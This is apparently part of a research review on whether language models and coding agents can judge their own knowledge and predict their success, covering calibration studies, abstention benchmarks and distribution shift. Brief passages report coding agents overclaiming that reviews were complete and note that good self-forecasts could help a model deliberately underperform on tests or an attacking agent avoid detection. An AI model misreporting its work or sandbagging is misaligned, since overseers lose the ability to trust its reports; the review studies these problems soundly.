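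They trained one version only on trivia and another on four kinds of task, and tested both on all four kinds plus school mathematics problems that neither had seen in training:

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
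| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Its Brier score for arithmetic was 0.19, worse than the 0.04 it reached after training on all four kinds of task. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers added an encyclopedia article containing the answer, even though they had trained the model to estimate P(IK) only on questions without added text.

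A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two models of equal size that had learned from different text, then looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on those that only the other did. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but the differences are small, and much of the score probably reflects how hard a question is in general.

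### What different measures of confidence capture

Besides P(True) and P(IK), there are several ways to measure a model's confidence, and the simplest is to use the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where each option is a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated in that format. In free-form answers, the probability can be split among different wordings of the same fact. Suppose a model asked for the first US president gives "Washington" a probability of 45%, "George Washington" 45% and "John Adams" 10%. Each correct answer looks doubtful, although together they have a probability of 90%. P(True) avoids this problem by turning the question into a choice between two letters.

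Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works even when a company does not publish its model's probabilities. These numbers tend to be coarse. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai (2026) in which more than 75% of the answers on a scale of 0 to 100 were one of three values. A supervisor cannot rank two answers that both have a stated confidence of 95. Using a scale of 0 to 20 consistently improved the results.

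Another method measures a model's consistency by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine attempts out of ten, its consistency is 90%, but its most common answer is wrong. The method detects random guesses but not mistakes that the model makes consistently. It also multiplies the computing needed for each question.

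How a model's confidence is measured can change how well it appears to know what it knows. Liu and colleagues compare two studies that measured how fully a model's confidence reflected the information available for judging an answer, with 1 as the ideal score. The first took confidence from the word probabilities of small open models and found scores of about 0.85 to 1.05. The second used numbers stated by models, including leading commercial ones, and found about 0.62 to 0.92. Because the studies tested different models, the method may not explain the whole difference.

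### Asking about effort and ability

Stated confidence may also be the wrong thing to ask for. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) drew on psychological research into how people evaluate situations. They had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including the effort the task took and their ability to do it. They counted high effort as a prediction of failure.

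For most models, ratings of effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 6.7 percentage points of AUROC for commercial models and 8.9 points for open ones. These averages somewhat overstate the advantage, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings for each model after seeing the results. But adding effort to a statistical model that already included confidence also improved its predictions, which is better evidence that effort provides information that confidence doesn't. Ratings of pleasantness and self-esteem added very little.

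Effort ratings were usually the best predictor for tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, while confidence and ability ratings did better when the model mainly had to recall a fact. This is probably because a model can recall a wrong date with as little effort as a right one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own effort helped to predict failure even after accounting for the length of the question and answer and for an outside rating of difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks. Both results suggest that the ratings depend partly on the model and not just on how hard a question looks, but the researchers do not claim that the models are observing their own processing.

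In another experiment, the models considered these qualities before answering and could decline. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% of the hard questions right when it had to answer them all. With the option to decline, it got 35% of the questions it answered right after considering its confidence, 39% after considering effort, and 42% after considering confidence, effort and ability together. This is a useful gain, but most of its answers were still wrong. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved by less than one percentage point, because it rarely declined the questions it went on to get wrong. This seems to be another case of monitoring without control, since its ratings before answering had become more informative but did little to improve its choice of which questions to decline.

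### Facts that models say they do not know

All these methods can also underrate a model. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated this because of a problem in finance. Analysts often test a forecasting model on past events, which is meaningless if the model already knows what happened. Some check for this simply by asking the model what it knows.

Qian and colleagues' benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one prompt, the model chooses the correct value from a short list. In another, each value appears twice, once with the claim "I know this value" and once as a guess. To measure knowledge, they used 1,340 of the facts, leaving out those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Random guessing would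 get about 27% of these right.

| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 claimed to know half as many facts as it got right. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts and the right answers cover only 1,340. The published counts imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of those 1,340.

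The 61% figure combines very different results from two periods. For facts from after GPT-5's late-2024 knowledge cutoff, the model always said it did not know, and it got 33% right, which is close to guessing. For earlier facts, it said it did not know 46% of the time, but still got 75% of those right. Its "I don't know" was therefore reliable only for facts from after the cutoff.

Some of this caution may be reasonable. Picking a share price from four options is easier than recalling it. GPT-5 was right about share prices 59% of the time, and a model with that accuracy has good reason not to say "I know". A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether a model is 60% sure or has no idea. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that asking for numerical confidence might give different results, and that a model may sometimes get the right value by extending a trend.

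Other models claimed to know more than they did. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021 but claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71% of the facts and was only slightly more accurate on those than on the rest.

The claims also changed with the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict a past value, it claimed to already know the outcome 39% of the time. When they also told it to answer as if the date were just before the event, that rate fell to 1%, while accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. An analyst who relied on that instruction would mistake the model's memory for forecasting skill.

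### Questions that have no answer

A model should also decline when nobody could answer the question as asked. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Their benchmark combines 20 collections of questions and includes more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some are mathematics problems from which the researchers deleted essential information.

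In a test of 20 models, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining from unanswerable questions. Results varied greatly by subject. Models recognised almost all the questions in one collection of well-known mysteries as unanswerable, but almost none of the medical cases that lacked key details.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on, and abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of the reasoning training. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

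Their written reasoning often contained doubt that did not appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but their answers do not reflect this. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause, because it favours definite answers. Their comparison of a single model at successive stages of training supports this, since the model abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

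The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both from early 2025, and the program that graded the responses agreed with human graders 88% of the time. Newer models may do better, although GPT-6 Luna fails in a similar way when it chooses among wrong legal options. The problem also appeared in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" and their largest model chose it far too rarely. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to abstain helped both the ordinary and the reasoning models in AbstentionBench, so part of the problem is that models do not abstain unless told to.

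### Why the errors run in both directions

Training explains much of the overconfidence. As the first section described, training that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. Kadavath and colleagues found that training on human ratings also made their models badly overconfident on multiple-choice questions, though flattening all the models' probabilities by the same factor largely corrected this on three tests.

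Models can claim to know less than they do, as well as more. In FinDendro, Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know 53% of the economic statistics and got 32% right, but it claimed to know far fewer share prices than it got right. Claims of knowledge may depend more on the type of question than on the particular fact. People often quote the inflation rate from memory but rarely quote a share's closing price on a given day, and a model that learned from human writing may have picked up the same habit.

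The accuracy of a confidence measure also depends on the examples used to train it. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia, it was mostly too low on school mathematics problems. After they trained it on four kinds of task, it was too high on the same problems.

A supervisor therefore can't correct a model by subtracting a fixed amount from its confidence, because the right correction for share prices could worsen the errors on inflation figures.

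### From single questions to long tasks

Accurate confidence on factual questions may be weak evidence that a model can predict its success on longer tasks. A model may know every command in a programming language and still fail to repair a program because it misreads the request or runs out of time. To forecast success, it would have to predict its own later decisions and the behaviour of its tools, and factual questions test neither. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that success was harder to predict on tasks with several steps of reasoning than on simple recall, and even these tasks were far shorter than a day's programming.

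Small errors in confidence also grow with the length of a task. On single questions, a gap of two percentage points between confidence and accuracy would count as excellent calibration. But suppose a task has 50 steps, the model must get every one right, and its mistakes are independent. If it estimates a 99% chance of success at each step, that implies a 61% chance of finishing the task. If the true chance at each step is 97%, the chance of finishing is only 22%.

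In real tasks, a model can often detect a mistake and go back to fix it, so a forecast that multiplied the chances of success at each step would be too low. How often a model detects its own mistakes is part of its competence, and researchers can measure it only by letting the model attempt whole tasks.

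## Tests of whether AI agents can predict their own success

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching files, editing code and running commands, and reading the results. Since late 2025, several research groups have asked agents to estimate their chance of finishing a task, then let them try it. Almost all the agents greatly overestimated their chances, but most were still somewhat better than random guessing at telling which tasks they were more likely to finish.

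### Forecasts for short coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues published three experiments in December 2025. The first used BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They showed each task to a model and asked for the percentage chance that it would solve the task in a single attempt, warning it that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had the model attempt the task.

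Despite the warning, every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and also seemed better at ranking tasks, although most Claude models still ranked them less well than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, so greater capability doesn't reliably bring better forecasts.

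The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for these short tasks and in the second experiment, so both are weak evidence about a model that can think about a task's difficulties before giving a number.

### The contract experiment

In the second experiment, each model acted as a software contractor and received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code, and got nothing for declining. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. After each accepted job, it was told the outcome, and the full history stayed in its prompt.

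The researchers drew the jobs from 271 BigCodeBench tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They built 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable jobs, and adjusted the jobs slightly for two models released later. Half the jobs were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per offer. Leaving out the tasks that only some models could solve probably made solvable jobs easier to tell from unsolvable ones. It also let a model do well by judging difficulty in general, without assessing its own particular abilities.

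GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or decisions over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many jobs at first, but by the fifth offer it was accepting about half, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. No model fully corrected its overconfidence. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth offer, although the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

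The models that improved did so mainly by declining more jobs, since their ability to rank the jobs hardly changed. Suppose a model accepts only the half of the jobs that it rates highest, and 65% of those succeed. It earns an average of 15 cents per offer (0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.15), while a model with the same ranking that accepted every job would earn nothing.

### Whether decisions follow stated confidence

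Barkan and colleagues wanted to know whether the poor results came from bad forecasts or bad decisions. If a success earns as much as a failure loses, a contractor who cares only about average profit should accept any job with a chance of success above 50%. A cautious contractor might require a higher chance. For each model and level of accumulated profit, the researchers found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted jobs from declined ones. Nearly all of the models' decisions were consistent with these thresholds.

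The thresholds also show how much losses count relative to gains in a model's choices. If a model with no profit so far is indifferent at a 70% chance of success, then 0.7 times the value of gaining a dollar equals 0.3 times the value of losing one, so a loss counts 2.3 times as much as a gain. All the models were cautious, in that losses counted more than gains. This caution explains how a small fall in confidence could lead to many more refusals. If the threshold is 70% and most forecasts are slightly above it, lowering them all by a few points moves many jobs below the threshold.

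Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities, and that the poor results came from the estimates. The consistent thresholds are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because each model wrote its forecast and its decision in the same line, so the forecast may have shaped the decision. The researchers also checked that the implied value of money always rises with profit, but their formula gives that result for any thresholds between 0% and 100%, so the check provides no further evidence.

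*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, which seems at first to contradict this conclusion, tested nine models on 100 problems and asked each for its confidence before and after solving them. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason more when their confidence was low. Anthropic's models often reasoned less on problems where they were confident, while several open models reasoned more on such problems.

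The two findings are compatible because Barkan and colleagues explicitly asked for a decision right after the forecast, while nobody asked the nine models to decide how long to think. A model may therefore use its confidence only when a prompt connects that confidence to a choice.

*LLMs Know When They Know* also describes a program, separate from the model, that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before and after each attempt to decide whether to try the problem again. Accuracy on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four attempts at every problem and having a model combine them reached only 53.7%. The gain came from problems where the model's confidence was low or moderate. Where its confidence was high, accuracy fell from 67% to 64%. It is less certain how much of the gain depends on the confidence scores. In a smaller test on 100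 problems, the program got 47% right, compared with 45.7% when it chose at random which problems to retry, a difference well within the margin of error.

Agents can also notice that a task is impossible and carry on anyway. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) tested an agent on 64 command-line tasks, each with a blocker such as a missing prerequisite or conflicting requirements. The agent identified the blocker in 54 of them but met the study's strict standard for handling it in only 26.

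Better forecasts would help overseers, but Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack could also use them to avoid failed attempts that might expose it. Accurate forecasts would also make it easier for a model that is deliberately underperforming on a test to hit a chosen score.

### Forecasts after every step

The third experiment used longer tasks. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real software project. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls (actions such as running a command). It estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work. These tasks are too long to solve in hidden reasoning before the first estimate, so four of the models ran with reasoning switched on.

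Most models' forecasts did not improve as they became familiar with each problem, although the researchers had expected them to. All the models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, was the only one to become substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing successes from failures after finishing than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

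The Sonnet models' discrimination rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first widened the confidence gap between successes and failures. But their confidence also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail, and the gap closed again. Several of the models recovered some discrimination when asked to reconsider the submitted work.

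Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found a different pattern in agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. They tested five open models on three question sets and asked the models for their confidence at every step. Halfway through a run, confidence separated successes from failures with an AUROC of at most 0.60. The AUROC stayed below 0.70 until 90% of the way through, then jumped to 0.85 at the end.

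An agent's early confidence may be a poor guide to its final answer because agents often abandon one line of search for another. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95% by the end after it found a promising name. The early figures concerned searches that the agent later dropped. On the collection with the longest runs, 87% of runs included at least one such change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run.

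For these research tasks, stopping a run halfway because of low confidence is a poor policy. Li and colleagues found that if a supervisor stopped every run with confidence below 80% at the midpoint, 68% of the stopped runs would have failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end of the run, 95% of the runs below the same threshold had failed, but these were only 46% of all failures. Restarting after a finished run with low confidence also produced more correct answers than interrupting runs partway, for a similar number of steps.

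Confidence was more informative midway through command-line tasks, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files and settings, which makes it harder to start over. Agents did change direction less often on these tasks. In all these results, however, researchers can identify the halfway point only after the run has ended, and a supervisor watching a live run doesn't know how long it will last.

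A high AUROC can also be misleading when it pools forecasts from different tasks and steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates three reasons why confidence might be higher in successful runs: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is near its end. On recorded runs from three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86. To test whether an agent can tell that an attempt is going badly, researchers have to compare several attempts at the same task at the same step. Barkan and colleagues recorded one attempt per task, so their results can't distinguish a hard task from a bad attempt.

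### Forecasts before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made with different amounts of information. One agent attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software problems that typically require changes to several files. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, this second agent could read the project's files but not run or change anything. During the work, it read the record of the run so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code).

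| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, forecast before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-finding review afterwards | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Across all models and methods, the predicted chance of success was 70% or higher in 62% of forecasts for failed tasks, but below 30% in only 11% of forecasts for successful tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting tasks averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank the tasks by their chance of success.

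For all three models, the forecast made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review afterwards, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser that uses QtWebEngine to display pages. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the exact internal name of the setting. After seeing the patch, the reviewer judged the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

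The example fits the explanation, but with only 100 tasks, the margin of error on each AUROC is more than ten points in either direction, so the overall difference could be due to chance. The results are stronger evidence that ordinary review adds little than that it does harm.

Confidence usually fell as the agents worked. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, which was below the true success rate. But confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so a supervisor could learn very little from the drop. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

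This fall in confidence contrasts with the findings of Barkan and colleagues, who saw the Claude Sonnet models grow more confident as they worked. The two experiments used different tasks and models. In the earlier one, the working agent also judged its own progress, while here a separate agent read the record with instructions to look for signs of confusion. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

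Reviews at the end were also much less informative than the final confidence of the web-searching agents, which had an AUROC of 0.85. The kind of task can't fully explain the difference, because final confidence on command-line tasks had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87. A more likely reason is that those agents had just done the work they were judging and had seen the results of their commands. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers saw only the patch and the project's files, and could not run tests.

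Agents' reports on their finished work can also be unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents left some assigned files unread in 68% of reviews, and 80% of the reports on those incomplete reviews either claimed full coverage or did not disclose that files were unread.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewer to search for bugs and gaps before estimating the chance of success, which reduced overconfidence. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, while the average cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

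An instruction to look for bugs might simply lower every forecast, which would improve calibration whenever the forecasts start too high. The researchers therefore compared how far the estimates fell on successful and failed patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so the bug search added no useful information. A standard statistical rescaling of the ordinary reviews achieved an ECE of 0.01, far better than the bug search. But the rescaled estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so their low error came mostly from staying close to 35% on every task, much like the flat system in the first section.

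The other two models lowered their estimates more on failed patches than on successful ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 16 against 8 for Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that their searches found real faults, though neither difference is statistically significant. One of the failed patches added a single line to make a library website's search return a missing identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that later code would still leave the identifier out of the results.

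Asking several models for forecasts is a poor substitute for a careful search for bugs. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, counting any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct, because the models were overconfident about the same tasks. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

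### Results from newer models

More recent models are still overconfident, but the degree varies widely. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open models to predict their success on 189 command-line tasks from two benchmarks. The large model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 15 on the harder one. The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated by 38 and 41 points, and a version of it trained further for such tasks overestimated by 22 and 24.

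On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21. The two small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by reporting 50% on every task. Even GLM-5.2 would have done slightly better, at about 0.20, by reporting its average success rate of 73% every time.

GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success for themselves on a task about authenticating users of a web service. In 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. This is one selected example, but it is what one would expect if the forecasts depended mostly on how the task looked and very little on which model was attempting it.

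Studies of leading commercial models found large differences between developers. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents predict their own scores on ProgramBench, which grades programs with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and their predictions had little relation to their actual results on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself consistently, and in several runs it predicted a score in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50%. But Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It predicted 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. *AgentTime* questioned the two newer models in a separate turn after the work and the two older models in the same turn, so the change between Opus versions may partly come from the method.

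The same difference between developers appeared when agents answered questions from documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence on nearly all its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. No model declined to answer any question, though the test gave no credit for declining.

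The largest gap between predicted and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and Arora (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. An audit removed 13 of them. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 62%, but it settled only nine, or about 10%. Its forecasts were far too high to plan a research programme around, though it tended to give the problems it settled higher chances than the others.

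The selection method probably widened this gap. When a model picks the problems with the highest estimates, it picks many whose estimates are too high. Likewise, an agent that chooses its own work would make its least reliable forecasts about the tasks it chose. Khaitan and colleagues also caution that these outcomes came from an exploratory campaign, so they don't measure the chance of success for a fixed amount of computing.

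### Models that underrate their general ability

Recent models, by contrast, seem to underestimate their overall ability. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and the recent models' estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. They also failed to identify their own version when the prompt left it out.

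Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a later model. Variengien suggests that models' views of themselves come mainly from text about earlier AI systems, and only a little from the many hard tasks they solved in training.

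This would explain how a model can underrate itself in general and still be overconfident about particular tasks. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 programming tasks. It might estimate that an AI model like itself would solve 45, because most of what it has read describes older and weaker models. But it might also give itself an 80% chance on each task when asked about them separately, because each description looks manageable and leaves out the complications that cause failures. The separate forecasts add up to 80 expected successes, which contradicts the overall estimate of 45, and neither figure is based on the model's actual record.

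That account is plausible but untested. Variengien calls the results quick, and a model might give a poor estimate because it doesn't know the index's scale. The evidence of overconfidence also comes mostly from older models, and Claude Opus 5 underrated its work on individual tasks as well. Anthropic's newest models may now rate themselves lower in general. Researchers could test this by asking the same model for both kinds of estimate on the same tasks and comparing the estimates with its results.

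### Comparisons with people

People also misjudge their own abilities, so a human comparison would help show whether these agents do worse. Barkan and colleagues did not test human forecasters. They cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better, but the questions were about trivia and hand-drawn illustrations. Repeating the comparison on long programming tasks would be expensive because skilled programmers would have to attempt hundreds of them.

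A supervisor needs a slightly different comparison, between the agent's forecast of its own success and the forecast of an experienced engineer who has looked at the task. That test would cost much less, since the engineer would only make forecasts and the agent would do the work. None of these studies included it, so they do not show whether a supervisor should prefer the agent's forecast to their own.

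## How self-assessment fails when conditions change

As the first section noted, a threshold set on old cases can fail on new ones. This happens when the new cases differ from the old, which researchers call distribution shift, or when the system itself has changed. Suppose a program reads invoices and either releases the amount due for payment or passes the invoice to a clerk:

| What changes | Example |
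|---|---|
| The inputs | New suppliers send invoices with an unfamiliar layout |
| The difficulty | Another office takes over the simple invoices, leaving only the messy ones |
| The share of each kind of case | Handwritten invoices become more common |
| The system | The developer replaces the model or rewrites its prompt |

These changes often happen together. For example, when the simple invoices disappear, both the mix of invoices and their average difficulty change. Any of these changes can break exchangeability, the assumption behind the conformal guarantees described earlier. Separating them is still useful because a check that detects one can miss another completely.

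### Why confidence stays high

A system's confidence depends on cues that accompanied correct answers in the cases it learned from. If those cues keep appearing when they no longer indicate a correct answer, confidence stays high while the answers get worse. One such cue is output consistency (covered in the next section), which can mislead because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

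Suppose the invoice program is most confident when it finds a clearly printed number beside the word "Total". In a test on 1,000 invoices, 800 have such a number, and the program gets 16 of those wrong. The owner sets the threshold to release these 800, with an error rate of 2%. Later, some new suppliers print the amount before tax beside "Total" and the amount due further down the page. Of the next 1,000 invoices, the program again releases 800, but 200 of them come from the new suppliers, and it gets 180 of those wrong. It also gets 12 of the other 600 wrong, so the error rate among released invoices rises to 24%. The program releases as many invoices as before, with the same average confidence, so the owner couldn't detect the problem from either figure.

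In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed that temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a network's raw scores by a constant, often fails when the data change even moderately. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues found that the raw confidence of question-answering models can be unreliable on questions from a new domain. They trained a separate program to predict the models' errors, and it predicted them better when it was also trained on examples from outside the original domain.

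More recent work on satellite and aerial images may explain why confidence can stay too high. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features, then degraded the test images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. The features from encoders trained on images of the Earth changed less than those from encoders trained on ordinary photographs, but lost just as much useful information. The classifier's confidence depends only on the features, so it changed little too. Confident errors on images whose features had changed a lot made up 14% of predictions with the Earth-trained encoders and 6% with the others.

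This evidence is only a correlation across a few encoders, which also differed in size and design. One of them, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident.

### How much abstaining still helps

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how well a system chooses which cases to answer by comparing it with an ideal version of itself. The ideal classifier answers every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. If it is right 80% of the time overall, it can answer 80% of cases without an error. If it answers 90% of cases, its accuracy is 80/90, or 89%. The gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the real classifier's accuracy when both answer the same share of cases.

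Rabanser and Papernot split the gap into five sources of error:

- cases whose correct label is uncertain even with perfect knowledge of the data
- a model too simple to learn the best rule
- confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order
- chance variation in a limited test sample
- imperfect training and distribution shift.

The split helps a developer decide what to improve, but the sources overlap. A larger model may make fewer errors and also rank them better. A shift in conditions usually harms both ranking and calibration.

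In experiments on small photographs, the gap between the real classifier and an ideal one with the same overall accuracy grew as artificial corruption became more severe. The gap also widened on a cancer-detection task when the test scans came from a different hospital system, but that test included only one such change, so it can't show how the gap grows with the size of a shift. Because the two classifiers are equally accurate overall, the growing gap reflects worse choices about which cases to answer rather than the fall in accuracy itself.

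In familiar conditions, abstaining on a few uncertain cases can noticeably improve accuracy. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, trained a classifier to separate simple sentences from complex ones in several languages. On the collection used for training and cross-validation, abstaining on the most uncertain 10% of sentences raised its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.81 to 0.85. But confidence taken directly from the classifier's output probabilities became less reliable on text from other domains.

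Lehmann and colleagues also measured the benefit of withholding the least confident 10% of answers. It fell to zero as the satellite images got worse, and for four of the 16 encoders it became slightly negative, meaning that the withheld answers were right more often than the released ones.

Part of this decline occurs because withholding answers can raise accuracy less when accuracy is already low. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, so withholding a tenth of the answers could have raised it by at most about 9 percentage points. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy was 15%, and even a perfect choice of which answers to withhold would have added less than 2 points.

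But the confidence ranking also became a poorer guide to errors, well before the classifiers were reduced to guessing. The gap between the real and ideal classifiers, averaged over all levels of coverage, grew from about 4 points on clean images to 19 under moderate cloud. Under motion blur, it grew from 4.5 points at the mildest level to 15 at the strongest, where average accuracy was still 47%.

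### Harder questions and a different mix

Difficulty can change even when the inputs are undamaged. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on multiple-choice science questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They set confidence thresholds intended to keep the error rate among released answers below 10%, then applied them to questions of a different difficulty.

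With a confidence threshold set on easy questions, the models answered none of the hard ones. The design nearly guaranteed this, because it classed questions as hard when the models' own confidence in them was low, and so below the threshold. When the questions were sorted by another model's confidence instead, Qwen3-4B answered some of the hard ones and got 23.3% of them wrong, more than twice the error limit.

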